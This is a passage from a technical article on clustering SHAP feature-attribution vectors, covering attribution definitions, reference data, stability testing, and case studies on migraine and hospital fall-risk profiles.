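They tested this with a logistic regression of loan defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the features by SHAP value under each definition and set up to ten of them to their averages, one at a time. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted log-odds of default much more. The test illustrates how the definitions differ, but its result was guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional SHAP value is exactly the amount by which the output changes when the feature is set to its average.

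Their second test used real activity data on 1,000 genes and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated set and ignore the others. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to the ignored ones. A biologist would probably prefer that, but someone asking whether the model decides two cases in the same way should use interventional SHAP, because it gives no credit to features that the model ignores.

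Kumar and colleagues point out a further problem with conditional SHAP: adding a copy of one feature can also change the credit given to the others. In the exclusive-or example, adding a copy of the second feature changes the conditional vector for (1, 0) from (0.25, 0.25) to about (0.33, 0.08, 0.08). Summing the values of related features corrects their effect on distances in simpler cases, but here the second feature and its copy sum to about 0.17 instead of the original 0.25.

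Interventional SHAP's weakness is that it runs the model on combinations of inputs that never occur. The first and third models in the table differ only on the impossible input (1, 0), yet their interventional vectors are (0.5, 0) and (0.25, 0.25). A model's output on such inputs may be arbitrary, because its training data contained nothing like them. Kumar and colleagues also cite work showing how to exploit this with a model that discriminates on real cases but not on the artificial ones that Kernel SHAP creates. People refused because of a protected attribute could then end up in a cluster whose refusals appear to depend on something else.

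Kumar and colleagues think that choosing either definition creates problems. Chen and colleagues think the choice should depend on whether the question is about the model or the data. Their answer seems better for clustering, since the analyst usually knows which of the two the question is about. But it doesn't address the criticism about multiplicative models, which applies to both definitions.

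### The choice of reference data

As applicants A and C showed, new reference data can change cosine distances even in a model that simply adds up its terms. Euclidean clusters stay the same there because every interventional vector shifts by the same amount. When features interact, the shift differs from case to case, and Euclidean clusters can change too. Exclusive-or shows how much this matters. Suppose each feature is 1 in only 20% of the reference data instead of half:

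| Share of 1s in the reference data | Vector for (1, 0) | Vector for (0, 1) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) | 0 |
| 20% | (0.64, 0.04) | (0.04, 0.64) | 0.85 |

The model and the cases are the same, but the two inputs now fall into different groups. When most people in the reference data have two zeros, a single 1 makes a case unusual, and the feature with the 1 gets most of the credit. Whether exclusive-or has main effects therefore depends on the reference data as well as the model.

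*Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives a similar example with a single reference point. At (1, 1), the product $x_1x_2$ gets the vector (0.5, 0.5) if the reference is (0, 0), and (0, 1) if it is (1, 0). The survey concludes that no attribution method is free of assumptions and recommends that researchers report theirs. For a clustering, that means reporting at least the reference data and how the analyst filled in unknown features.

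The analyst should choose reference data that fit the question. Kumar and colleagues interpret SHAP values as explaining why a case got its output instead of the average output, and note that there may be no real case that could get the average. For example, no input to exclusive-or gives its average output of 0.5. A lender who wants to explain refusals could use accepted applicants as the reference set, then repeat the clustering with all applicants as the reference set to see which groups remain.

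### Sampling error

Sampling can create differences between vectors even when the definition and the reference data suit the question. Suppose an analyst estimates SHAP values for exclusive-or using one random feature order per case. The input (1, 0) then gets either (0, 0.5) or (0.5, 0). Many copies of this input would form two tight clusters about 0.71 apart, solely because the computer drew different feature orders.

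With 100 random orders per case, each SHAP value has a standard error of 0.025, so the two false clusters merge into one small cloud. Halving the error again would take 400 orders. Kernel SHAP has the same problem, although it samples subsets instead of orders.

Using the same sample of feature subsets and the same background data for every case ensures that two cases get identical SHAP estimates if the model gives them the same average output on every subset. These estimates may still be wrong, but their errors can't separate the two cases.

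### One leaf, two vectors

SHAP can merge cases that one might want to separate, as with exclusive-or, and it can also separate cases that a model treats identically. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) discusses a small tree with two yes-or-no features. If $x_1$ is 1, the output is 1, whatever $x_2$ is. If $x_1$ is 0, the output is 1.5 when $x_2$ is 1 and −0.5 when $x_2$ is 0. The four inputs are equally common, so the baseline is 0.75.

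At (1, 1), $x_1$ alone guarantees the output, but its SHAP value is 0. Learning $x_1$ first raises the average output from 0.75 to 1, and learning it second lowers the average from 1.25 to 1, so the two changes cancel. The feature $x_2$ has a SHAP value of 0.25 even though it makes no difference to this case.

Létoffé and colleagues use this example to criticize individual explanations. The vectors for all four inputs show that it is also a problem for clustering:

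| Input | Output | SHAP vector |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | (0, 0.25) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (0.5, −0.25) |
| (0, 1) | 1.5 | (0, 0.75) |
| (0, 0) | −0.5 | (−0.5, −0.75) |

The inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0) reach the same leaf by the same path, but their SHAP vectors are 0.71 apart. The vector for (1, 1) is 0.5 away from the one for (0, 1), which reaches a different leaf and has a different output. An analyst who links cases at most 0.6 apart would group (1, 1) with (0, 1) and leave (1, 0) on its own.

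SHAP values compare each case with the average. When $x_1$ is unknown, an $x_2$ of 1 does go with a higher output. This is reasonable to measure, but it doesn't show which features determined the output in this case.

Létoffé and colleagues and *The Explanation Game* (2025) both trace the problem to the value function $v$ rather than the Shapley formula. Both propose to base $v$ on whether the known features guarantee the prediction. In the simplest version, $v(S)$ is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. The cases (1, 1) and (1, 0), which share a leaf, then both have the vector (1, 0), so they fall in the same group.

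This simple version lacks local accuracy, so cases with close vectors can have very different predictions. For the inputs (0, 1) and (0, 0), it takes both features to guarantee the output, so each input gets (0.5, 0.5), although one output is 1.5 and the other is −0.5. All four exclusive-or inputs also get (0.5, 0.5). An analyst could use these scores to find out which features settled each case, but would have to compare the outputs separately.

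### How the output responds to small changes

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether attributions can show how a model responds to a change in one feature. Its main theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP. Completeness is another name for local accuracy. A method is linear if, in a model without interactions, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's own term.

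In a flexible class of models, such as neural networks, a feature's SHAP value doesn't determine whether the output rises, falls or stays the same when the feature changes slightly. For any case, feature and attribution, the class contains models with each of these responses that give the feature exactly that attribution. This is possible because SHAP values depend on the baseline, so changing the model far from the case can change the attribution without affecting the output nearby. Someone who knows only the attribution therefore can't be sure of predicting the response better than by random guessing. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models.

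The theorem is about different models, whereas clustering compares cases within one model. But even within one model, two cases can have the same SHAP value for a feature and respond differently when that feature changes. Kumar and colleagues use the function $2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The baseline is 0, and both $x = 0$ and $x = 2$ have a SHAP value of 1. Raising $x$ slightly increases the output in the first case and lowers it in the second.

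Applicants A and B are another example. Their vectors are identical, but reducing the debt ratio by 0.1 would take B from 0.55 to 0.45 and get B the loan. With the same reduction, A would go from 0.90 to 0.80 and still be refused. Both would be accepted with a debt ratio below 0.5, so the group shares a reason, but A needs a larger reduction than B.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because SHAP might work better on the models people train than a theorem about all possible models suggests. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP was close to random guessing both at predicting which direction of change would raise the output and at finding the features to which the output was most sensitive. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but they were no better than guessing on images.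 The experiments didn't cover tree ensembles, which most clustering studies use.

As an alternative, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest running the model many times with the feature changed, although *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that they don't clearly suggest one and proposes attributing outputs to groups of features. An analyst who wants to advise the members of a cluster can do these runs for each member, instead of inferring the direction of the change from the cluster's average SHAP values.

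## What the groups show about the model

A clustering algorithm only assigns cases to groups. To learn about the model from a group, an analyst has to describe what its cases share, then check that the model responds to the features in that description.

### Averages and waterfall plots

The most common description is the group's mean attribution vector, which contains each feature's average SHAP value over the members. Averaging local accuracy over a group $g$ gives

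$$\bar f_g = v(\varnothing) + \sum_{i=1}^{p} \bar\phi_{i,g}$$

where $\bar f_g$ is the group's average output and $\bar\phi_{i,g}$ is the average SHAP value of feature $i$. A waterfall plot draws this sum. It starts at the baseline and adds one bar per feature, longest first, with each bar beginning where the previous one ended. Analysts usually draw one for a single case. In their 2026 paper, Lin and Fukuyama show a person from the census data whose predicted log-odds of a high income are −6.75. By far the longest bar is for capital gains, because this person made none. They call the drawing a clustered waterfall plot when the bars show averages over a cluster.

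A group's average can differ from every applicant in it. For the group {A, B, C}, the waterfall plot of the averages starts at 2.5, falls to 1 because of the clean payment records and rises to 1.33 because of the debts. That is below the cut-off of 1.5, so the plot seems to describe an accepted applicant, although the lender refused two of the three. The debts appear to matter little because C's contribution of −1 cancels much of A's and B's contributions of 1 each. The average absolute value is 1, which shows that debts affect everyone in the group but not in which direction. The medoid, A or B, is a real applicant but gives no information about C.

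The tolerance of a decision type limits this problem. If any two vectors in a group are at most $\varepsilon$ apart, a feature's SHAP values can't differ by more than $\varepsilon$ within the group, so the feature can't have large opposite contributions there. K-means groups have no such limit, and neither do the long chains that single linkage and HDBSCAN can produce. For these groups, it helps to report the range of each feature's SHAP values next to the average.

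### Waterfall plots for several classes

When a model has several classes, a feature contributes a different amount to each class, and a single bar can't show this. Lin and Fukuyama replace the bars with arrows in a space that has one dimension per class. The arrows are placed end to end to form a path, which ends at the group's average prediction. An analyst can draw the paths in two dimensions by keeping only two of the classes or by using principal component analysis. If two paths take different routes to nearby end points, the model makes similar predictions for the two groups but for different reasons.

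Their 2025 study of Alzheimer's disease had two clusters of people with mild impairment. The average SHAP values of the interview-based dementia rating were:

| Cluster | Normal cognition | Mild impairment | Alzheimer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.52 | 0.92 | −1.50 |
| Second | −4.31 | 1.19 | −0.50 |

The rating supports mild impairment by a similar amount in both clusters, but it counts mainly against Alzheimer's in the first and mainly against normal cognition in the second. A waterfall plot for the mild-impairment class alone would not show this difference.

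Flattening the paths to two dimensions can also hide differences between them when there are more than three classes. With three classes, subtracting each feature's average across the classes puts every path in a plane, so the drawing loses nothing that affects the class probabilities. With ten classes, the same step leaves nine dimensions, so a flat drawing omits seven, and two paths that look alike may differ in those.

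### Rules in the original features

The lender can't tell from a mean SHAP value of 1 for debts that the debt ratio was above 0.5. To learn that, the analyst has to go back to the inputs and find a rule that picks out the group.

*VINE* (Britton, 2019) uses one-split decision trees to describe its groups. It clusters curves instead of SHAP values. To draw each case's curve, it varies one feature over its range, holds the others fixed and records the model's output. It groups cases whose curves have similar slopes, then finds the single feature and threshold that best separate each group from all other cases. If two groups have nearly the same rule, it merges them. A tree will find some rule for any group, even a meaningless one, so Britton also fits rules to random groups as a baseline for judging how accurate the real groups' rules are.

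A single split is easy to read but can't describe every group. Clustering SHAP values puts the exclusive-or inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) together, and no single threshold on either input separates them from (0, 0) and (1, 1) better than guessing. A two-level tree can separate them, but its description is longer.

A rule describes where a group lies in the inputs, so it can also name a feature that the model never uses. In the version of the credit example with the overdraft question, "has an overdraft" picks out the same people as "debt ratio above 0.5", and an algorithm that searches for short rules could return either. If the analyst used interventional SHAP, the mean attribution vector shows which feature the model used, because the overdraft has a SHAP value of 0.

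### Splitting the inputs first

Some methods describe the groups as they find them. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) divides the data by simple conditions on the features, chosen to leave as little interaction as possible within each region. Its example model includes the term $3x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ averages 0 and $x_2$ is 1 or −1 equally often. On average, $x_1$ seems to have no effect. Splitting on $x_2$ reveals an effect of $3x_1$ where $x_2$ is 1 and $-3x_1$ where $x_2$ is −1.

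Clustering SHAP vectors can't reliably separate cases that respond in opposite ways, because such cases can have the same vector when the model multiplies features.

SHAP values can also separate cases that a regional description would keep together, as they did for two inputs in the same leaf of a tree. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) describes a model that uses only $x_1$ and $x_2$ when $x_6$ is negative, and only $x_3$ and $x_4$ when it is positive. For a case with a negative $x_6$, changing $x_3$ does not affect the output. But $x_3$ still gets credit, because the Shapley formula includes orders in which $x_6$ is not yet known. If $x_3$ has a coefficient of 1 and an average of 0, and $x_6$ is positive half the time, a value of 4 for $x_3$ gets a SHAP value of 1. Two cases that differ only in $x_3$ can therefore land in different clusters.

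Their alternative, R-LOCO, trains a new model without each feature in turn and measures how much the prediction error for each case increases. It clusters the cases by these increases and then assigns each cluster a region of the input space. The average increase in a region is the explanation for every case in it. Unlike SHAP, R-LOCO measures whether a feature is needed for accurate predictions. If two features are copies of each other, leaving out either one does not increase the error, so both get 0 even if the original model relies heavily on one of them.

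### Cohort explanation

Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CohEx*, look for groups that have both a shared explanation and a region of their own. They call these groups cohorts and judge them by five criteria:

- **Generalizability:** the attributions of the members are close to the cohort's average.
- **Conciseness:** there are few cohorts.
- **Disjointness:** the cohorts occupy separate regions of the input space.
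- **Locality:** the explanation depends only on how the model behaves inside the cohort.
- **Stability:** repeated runs find the same cohorts, and adding one random case to a cohort hardly changes its explanation.

Ordinary SHAP values fail the locality criterion because their baseline depends on the whole reference set. Meng and colleagues measure this failure by altering a model so that it sometimes gives random outputs outside a cohort but behaves as before inside it, then recording how much the cohort's explanation changes.

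Their algorithm alternates between forming cohorts and explaining them:

1. Choose random cases as centers, and assign every case to the nearest center by its feature values.
2. Recompute each case's attributions with only its own cohort as the reference data.
3. Add or remove centers to make the attributions within each cohort more alike. Cases still go to the nearest center by feature values, which keeps the cohorts disjoint.
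4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the result stops improving, then start again from other random centers and keep the best result.

One test used SHAP values for an XGBoost model of hourly bicycle rentals, with about four cohorts. The comparison included VINE, a tree-based method called REPID, and a one-pass version of CohEx that computes the attributions only once. Lower numbers are better in the first two columns. Agreement between runs is 100% for identical groupings and about 0% for groupings that match only by chance.

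| Method | Spread of attributions within cohorts | Change when the model changes elsewhere | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VINE | 0.66 | 3.60 | 80% |
| REPID | 1.16 | 2.53 | 100% |
| One-pass version | 0.48 | 3.19 | 39% |
| CohEx | 0.32 | 0.50 | 44% |

CohEx had the most uniform and most local explanations, but its cohorts varied a lot from run to run, which Meng and colleagues list as a limitation. This instability probably matters more than a small gain in uniformity to anyone who plans to act on the cohorts.

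Some of the gain in uniformity also comes from the change of reference data. Suppose the lender makes {A, B} a cohort and uses it as its own reference set. The baseline is then 2, both applicants score 2, and all their SHAP values are 0. The values have no spread, but they no longer explain why the applicants were refused. By local accuracy, a cohort's average SHAP values always sum to zero when the cohort is its own reference set. The SHAP values then describe how members differ from each other, not what sets the cohort apart.

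Recomputing the values within a group can be what an analyst wants. In another test, a small decision tree predicted an illness from age and family history. The attributions, this time from LIME, gave age more weight for almost every patient. CohEx found a region where family history mattered more, and the model's decision boundary there does depend mainly on family history. An analyst who wants to know why a group gets its outcome should keep the wider reference set, and recompute the values within the group only to study what distinguishes its members.

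### One small tree per group

Pensa, Crombach and colleagues (2025), in *Combining SHAP-driven Co-clustering and Shallow Decision Trees to Explain XGBoost*, describe each group with several rules at once. Their method has four steps:

1. For each case, take every feature's largest absolute SHAP value across the classes, and divide by the case's highest value, so that the top feature gets 1.
2. Co-cluster the table, which means grouping its rows and columns at the same time. The algorithm looks for groups of cases that are strongly associated with groups of features, and it chooses the number of groups itself.
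3. For each group of cases, keep the features that are at least as important there as the average feature in their column group.
4. Train a small decision tree on those features to reproduce XGBoost's predictions for the group.

Step 1 drops the signs of the SHAP values, which puts all four credit applicants in one group, but the small tree still separates them. One branch predicts refusal for people with at least 2 missed payments, and a second split on the debt ratio separates A and B from C.

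Pensa and colleagues measured fidelity, the share of test cases for which the small trees gave the same prediction as XGBoost, on 20 public data sets. The rivals were a method that condenses the whole XGBoost model into one tree and a method that fits a tree to each cluster of training cases without using SHAP values. Averaged over the 20 data sets, the published figures are:

| Method | Fidelity | Conditions per explanation |
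|---|---|---|
| Co-clustering of SHAP values | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| One condensed tree | 0.90 | 7.1 |
| Trees on clusters of cases | 0.88 | 2.7 |

Co-clustering gave the shortest explanations on average without losing fidelity. Its fidelity was higher than the single tree's, but the difference was not statistically significant. Co-clustering's fidelity ranged from 1.00 on voting records to 0.62 on a heart-disease data set. When a small tree's prediction for a case differs from XGBoost's, the method returns the SHAP values instead of a rule.

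Pensa and colleagues suggest that an insurer accused of discrimination could search the trees for suspicious rules. But each rule applies only to members of its group, and identifying those members requires the XGBoost model's SHAP values. A customer who reads "fewer than two accidents, low mileage, low risk" could meet both conditions but belong to another group, which has a different tree. High fidelity shows only that the trees' predictions match those of XGBoost, and the trees could achieve this by using features correlated with the ones XGBoost uses.

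### Three models on the same data

If clusters describe a model, training another kind of model on the same data should change them. In their 2026 paper, Lin and Fukuyama trained a decision tree, an XGBoost model and a neural network on three data sets. The accuracies on test data were:

| Data | Decision tree | XGBoost | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with two routes to one class | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
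| Handwritten digits | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

On the simulated data, UMAP maps of the SHAP vectors showed the same four main groups for all three models, including both routes to the third class. The decision tree's map also had many tiny clusters, each corresponding to one leaf of the tree. A single tree splits the inputs at a limited number of thresholds, so it can produce only a limited number of different SHAP vectors.

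On the Alzheimer's data, the tree's vectors again clustered by leaf, while XGBoost's formed several separate subgroups within each diagnosis. The neural network's vectors put people with normal cognition in one cluster and everyone else on a continuous path from mild impairment to Alzheimer's. People in the same XGBoost subgroup still tended to lie near one another on the network's map, but there were no gaps between the subgroups.

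This can happen in the credit model. Suppose the lender replaces the jump at a debt ratio of 0.5 with a slope, so that the debt points rise steadily from 0 at a ratio of 0.4 to 2 at a ratio of 0.6. B now scores 1.5 and C scores 0.5, and all four applicants get the same decisions as before. But the distance between B's and C's vectors shrinks from 2 to 1, and other applicants with ratios between theirs fill the gap, so the two decision types become two ends of a range.

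However, the models weren't all compared on the same patients. The neural network couldn't handle missing data, so Lin and Fukuyama used only the 737 patients with complete records for it, compared with 2,422 for the other two models. Some of XGBoost's subgroups could reflect which patients had missing measurements. Lin and Fukuyama also warn that UMAP can exaggerate gaps between groups. Their clustered waterfall plots, which don't depend on UMAP's layout, showed three bundles of paths for each model, one per diagnosis, so the broad groups are better supported than the finer ones.

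### When the most accurate model has the blurriest groups

On the digits, the decision tree's vectors again clustered by leaf, and XGBoost's clustered by digit. The neural network was the most accurate of the three, but only its vectors for 5, 7, 8 and 9 formed clear clusters. Its vectors for the other six digits were mixed together.

Lin and Fukuyama attribute this to the network's convolutional design, which detects curves and edges wherever they appear in an image. SHAP instead assigns credit to individual pixels. The same stroke in two pictures of the same digit often falls on different pixels, so its credit ends up in different columns of the table.

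Suppose a stroke contributes 3 points, spread evenly over nine pixels. Each pixel contributes 1/3, so together they form a vector of length 1, as nine copies of one feature would. If another picture has the same stroke on nine different pixels, the two vectors are $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ apart. A picture where the stroke contributes nothing is only 1 away from either. So by straight-line distance, a picture is closer to one without this evidence than to one with the same evidence in a different place.

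Summing SHAP values over larger squares reduces the problem. If both strokes fall within the same square, each contributes 3 to it and the distance is 0. But larger squares can also combine different strokes, and they don't help when the evidence moves across the picture, as the source tag did in the horse photographs. Sampling noise may also have blurred the digits.

The number of groups and the gaps between them depend partly on the kind of model and on the units that receive credit, so the number of groups can differ from the number of mechanisms. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* found a related problem when clustering the explanations of many fitted models instead of many cases. Its procedure found five groups in data built with two alternative explanations, and an average of two groups when the labels had been shuffled so that there were no real groups to find.

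### Testing a description by changing the input

Clusters are most useful for forming hypotheses about the model. Groups with similar outputs but different mean SHAP vectors suggest that the model reaches the same output in several ways. For example, in their 2019 kidney study, Lundberg and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the SHAP values and found two main categories of risk factors, which identified different people at risk of kidney failure.

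A large contribution from a feature that shouldn't matter suggests that the model relies on an unwanted cue. Britton describes a model of pneumonia risk that treated asthma as protective. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but doctors treated these patients so aggressively that they did better in the records. A cluster of patients whose SHAP values showed asthma lowering their predicted risk would have been a clear warning.

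To test such a hypothesis, the analyst changes the named feature, leaves the others alone and runs the model again. The description of {A, B} implies that their debts raise their scores and that missed payments don't explain their refusals. D should show the opposite pattern:

| Applicant | Original score | Debt ratio set to 0.3 | Missed payments set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 |
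| D | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The scores change as expected. Including D matters because a feature that lowered everyone's score equally would say little about what distinguishes the groups.

Averaging the changes over a group can hide them. With the term $3x_1x_2$, for example, opposite changes cancel. Britton similarly criticizes partial dependence plots because they show only the average output as one feature varies. Plotting a separate curve for each member of the group shows the opposite changes.

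Changing one feature at a time can also miss a real cue. Suppose a model raises an alarm if either of two warnings is present. When both are present, each has a positive SHAP value, but the alarm turns off only if both are removed. If two features have similar contributions throughout a group, the analyst should change them together as well as separately.

When features are correlated, altering a case can produce an impossible one. Interventional SHAP has the same weakness. Britton gives the example of a health data set in which the test assigns children the height of a tall adult. It's safer to take replacement values from real cases that resemble the member in other respects. With images, the analyst can fill the altered area in several ways, as in the tests of the airplane borders.

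If the true outcomes are available, the analyst can also look for groups in which the model is often wrong. Some of these groups will turn up by chance. Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of cases and a clustering makes 20 groups of 50 cases each. If the errors are spread at random, there is a 39% chance that at least one group has an error rate of 20% or more. Errors are also more common near a cut-off, so a group of borderline cases will have many errors whichever features drive its predictions. The analyst can best judge such a group by comparing it with other cases that have similar predictions, preferably new ones that were not used to find the group. If the group still does worse, changing the feature with the largest contribution can show whether the wrong predictions depend on it.

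## Whether the groups are stable and say anything about the world

Changing an applicant's inputs can show that the description of a group is true of the model. Researchers often want to claim more and present their clusters as types of patient or types of fault. Such a claim can be false even if every SHAP value is correct. It combines three separate claims, each of which needs its own test:

| Claim | Test |
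|---|---|
| The groups recur. | Resample the cases, retrain the model, cluster again and compare the groupings. |
| The groups add something to the prediction. | Compare them with bands of predicted risk and with clusters of the raw inputs. |
| The groups are real kinds of patient, borrower or fault. | Check whether they differ in an outcome that the model never saw. |

Groups can pass one test and fail the others. For example, if the lender sorted applicants by the first letter of their surnames, it would get the same groups every time but learn nothing from them about anyone's debts.

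### Silhouette scores

Several of the earlier studies used the silhouette score to choose the number of groups. For a case $x$, let $a(x)$ be its average distance to the other members of its group, and $b(x)$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The silhouette of $x$ is

$$s(x) = \frac{b(x) - a(x)}{\max\{a(x),\, b(x)\}}$$

The score of a clustering is the average silhouette of all cases, and it lies between −1 and 1. If applicant C shares a group with A and B, C's silhouette is (3 − 2)/3 ≈ 0.33, because C is 2 away from both of them and 3 away from D.

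A high silhouette score doesn't require a gap between the groups. Suppose 1,000 applicants differ only in the SHAP value of their debts, which is spread evenly from −3 to 3. Cutting this range in the middle gives two groups with an average silhouette of about 0.63, although the applicants just on either side of the cut are almost identical.

Real groups can also have a low silhouette score. Suppose two groups have centers 6 points apart, and each of 50 features adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Two members of the same group are then about 10 points apart and two members of different groups about 11.7, so the silhouette score is only about 0.14. But a boundary halfway between the centers would put about 1 case in 700 on the wrong side.

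The score is therefore more informative when compared with the score of data that has no groups. The analyst can simulate cases with the same averages and correlations as the real SHAP table and cluster them in the same way. If the simulated cases score just as high, the real score is not evidence of distinct groups.

### Measuring whether groups recur

The usual way to test stability is the bootstrap. The analyst draws as many cases as there are in the data, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Clustering this new sample gives new groups. For each original group $G$, the analyst finds the most similar new group $H$ and computes the Jaccard coefficient:

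$$J(G, H) = \frac{|G \cap H|}{|G \cup H|}$$

If $G$ has 10 members and $H$ contains 8 of them and 2 other cases, the coefficient is 8/12 ≈ 0.67. The average over many resamples measures how stable $G$ is. By a common rule of thumb, a group is stable if its average is 0.75 or more and unreliable if it is below 0.6.

The adjusted Rand index compares two whole groupings by looking at pairs of cases. Let $P$ be the number of pairs that share a group in the first grouping, $Q$ the number that do in the second, $T$ the number that do in both, and $M$ the number of all pairs. Then

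$$\text{ARI} = \frac{T - PQ/M}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q) - PQ/M}$$

The number of shared pairs expected by chance is $PQ/M$, so the index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The lender's SHAP groups are {A, B}, {C} and {D}, and the groups by outcome are {A, B, D} and {C}. Here $P = 1$, $Q = 3$, $T = 1$ and $M = 6$, so the index is 0.5/1.5 ≈ 0.33. The groups by inputs are {B, C}, {A} and {D}. Comparing the SHAP groups with these gives an index of −0.2, slightly worse than chance.

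Groups can be stable even when no gap separates them. With 1,000 applicants spread evenly from −3 to 3, k-means with two centers splits the range near 0 in every resample, and only about 1% of the applicants change groups.

The result also depends on what the analyst resamples. Drawing new rows from a finished SHAP table tests the clustering but keeps the model fixed. To test the model as well, the analyst has to retrain it on each resample, compute new SHAP values for the same held-out cases and cluster those. The analyst should then compare the groups' average SHAP vectors as well as their members, because two models can produce the same groups for different reasons. For example, if debt ratio and overdraft carry the same information, one retrained model may rely on debt ratio and another on overdraft, yet both would group the same applicants together.

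### Three groups of migraine patients

A recent medical study reports nearly all of these measures. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable machine learning reveals threshold associations and distinct phenotypes linking migraine features*, studied white matter hyperintensities in 171 women with migraine in Hong Kong. These are bright areas on brain scans that can indicate damage to small blood vessels. An XGBoost model predicted the logarithm of their total volume from ten features, including age, household income, blood pressure and the frequency of attacks. K-means then divided the women's SHAP vectors into three groups:

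| Group | Women | Median age | Mean volume (mL) | Silhouette | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age-Dominant | 16 | 57.5 | 0.59 | 0.148 | 0.64 |
| Cumulative Risk | 59 | 62.0 | 2.36 | 0.243 | 0.77 |
| Migraine-Dominant | 96 | 43.0 | 0.85 | 0.308 | 0.58 |

Across 1,000 bootstrap resamples, only the Cumulative Risk group reached a stability score of 0.75. The Migraine-Dominant group was the least stable, even though it contains more than half of the women and has the highest silhouette score. The average silhouette score for all three groups was 0.271, less than half the score for the evenly spread applicants, so it is weak evidence of clear boundaries between the groups.

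The model is also weak. It explained 22% of the variance in women held out of training. This fell to 10% when Yang and colleagues repeated the feature selection inside each training set, which is a fairer test. The main predictors and the shapes of their effects held up in that test, but the researchers don't report whether the three groups did.

The groups might have reflected only age, so the SHAP vectors of the 87 women between 38 and 60 were clustered again. The new groups matched the original ones with an adjusted Rand index of 0.92, which suggests that the grouping doesn't depend on comparing the youngest women with the oldest. This is weaker evidence of stability than the bootstrap, because it uses a single subset and the same SHAP values, and ages within the subset still differ by up to 22 years.

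To test whether the SHAP groups add anything to simpler groupings, Yang and colleagues also clustered the women by raw values of age, attack frequency, attack duration and pain. These clusters had an agreement index of 0.07 with the SHAP groups. Dividing the women at the median age and median severity gave 0.29. The SHAP groups are therefore clearly different from both alternatives, but a random grouping would also have an index near 0, so low agreement doesn't show that the SHAP groups are better. The raw clusters also used only four of the model's ten features and left out household income, which had the second-largest average SHAP value, so part of the disagreement could come from the missing features rather than the use of SHAP values.

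The SHAP values don't fully support the names of the groups. In the woman chosen to represent the Age-Dominant group, age raised the prediction by 0.19, while infrequent attacks lowered it by 0.57 and their short duration by another 0.42. Her prediction is low mainly because her migraine is mild. For the woman representing the Migraine-Dominant group, the three largest migraine contributions are all between 0.06 and 0.07. It's misleading to say that migraine dominates her prediction, because her predicted volume is close to the average and there is hardly any deviation to explain.

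The model was trained to predict volume, so the groups' different volumes are not independent evidence. Comparing the groups with three bands of predicted volume would show how much of the difference comes from the predictions alone. Yang and colleagues call the groups hypotheses that need validation in other patients.

### Nine profiles of patients at risk of falling

A much larger study tested its groups on patients whose records had not been used to form the groups. In *Explainable SHAP-space fall risk profiling from electronic health records for inpatient prevention*, Schulte-Althoff, Krappen and colleagues (2026) used the records of 932,102 patients at a German university hospital, about 1.1% of whom fell during a stay. They set aside 20% of the patients and trained an ensemble of models on the rest to predict falls. The system flags anyone with a predicted risk of at least 8%.

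The researchers used k-means to cluster the SHAP vectors of 3,016 patients in the development data who had fallen and whom the model had flagged into nine profiles. They then fixed the nine centers and assigned each of the 9,139 flagged patients in the held-out data to the nearest one. Of these held-out patients, 15.9% fell.

The profiles were fairly stable, with an average adjusted Rand index of 0.856 over 100 bootstrap resamples. The silhouette score was only 0.155, so the boundaries between profiles are probably not sharp. Seven profiles would have been more stable, and Schulte-Althoff and colleagues describe nine as a useful level of detail, not as the one correct number. Their system sensibly leaves a new patient unassigned if the patient is further from the nearest profile's center than 90% of that profile's original members. It assigned 93% of the flagged held-out patients to a profile.

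SHAP clustering separated high-risk from low-risk patients much better than clustering the raw features did. The share of patients who fell ranged from 12.5% in one SHAP profile to 45.0% in another. With five ways of clustering the raw features, also fitted on the development data, the highest and lowest fall rates were only 7 to 11 percentage points apart.

But cases with close SHAP vectors must also have close predictions, so this advantage may come from the predictions alone. The main comparison doesn't include groups based on bands of predicted risk, but the paper's figures for different alarm thresholds allow a rough version of that comparison. At a 50% threshold, the model catches about 16% of the 2,164 held-out patients who fell, and 81% of the patients it flags fell, which implies about 430 flagged patients. Among the roughly 8,700 patients flagged only at the lower threshold, about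 13% fell.

| Grouping of the flagged patients | Lowest fall rate | Highest fall rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine SHAP profiles | 12.5% | 45.0% | 3.6 |
| Two bands, split at a predicted risk of 50% | about 13% | about 81% | about 6 |

A single threshold on the predicted risk therefore separates the patients more strongly than the nine profiles do. A hospital that only wants to know who is most likely to fall should use the predicted risk.

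The profiles are more useful for telling apart patients with similar risk. In one, 13.8% of patients fell, and early rehabilitation and physical therapy contributed most to the model's predictions. In another, 13.6% fell, and complex treatments and cancer therapy contributed more. Risk bands would put most of these patients together. Schulte-Althoff and colleagues suggest that nurses could check mobility in the first profile, and fatigue or nerve damage from treatment in the second.

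### What groups can add to a good prediction

There is a limit to how much any such groups can improve the prediction of falls. Suppose that a model's output $f(X)$ is the true probability of a fall given the inputs $X$. A patient's group, $g(X)$, also depends only on the inputs. If $Y$ is 1 for a patient who falls and 0 otherwise, then

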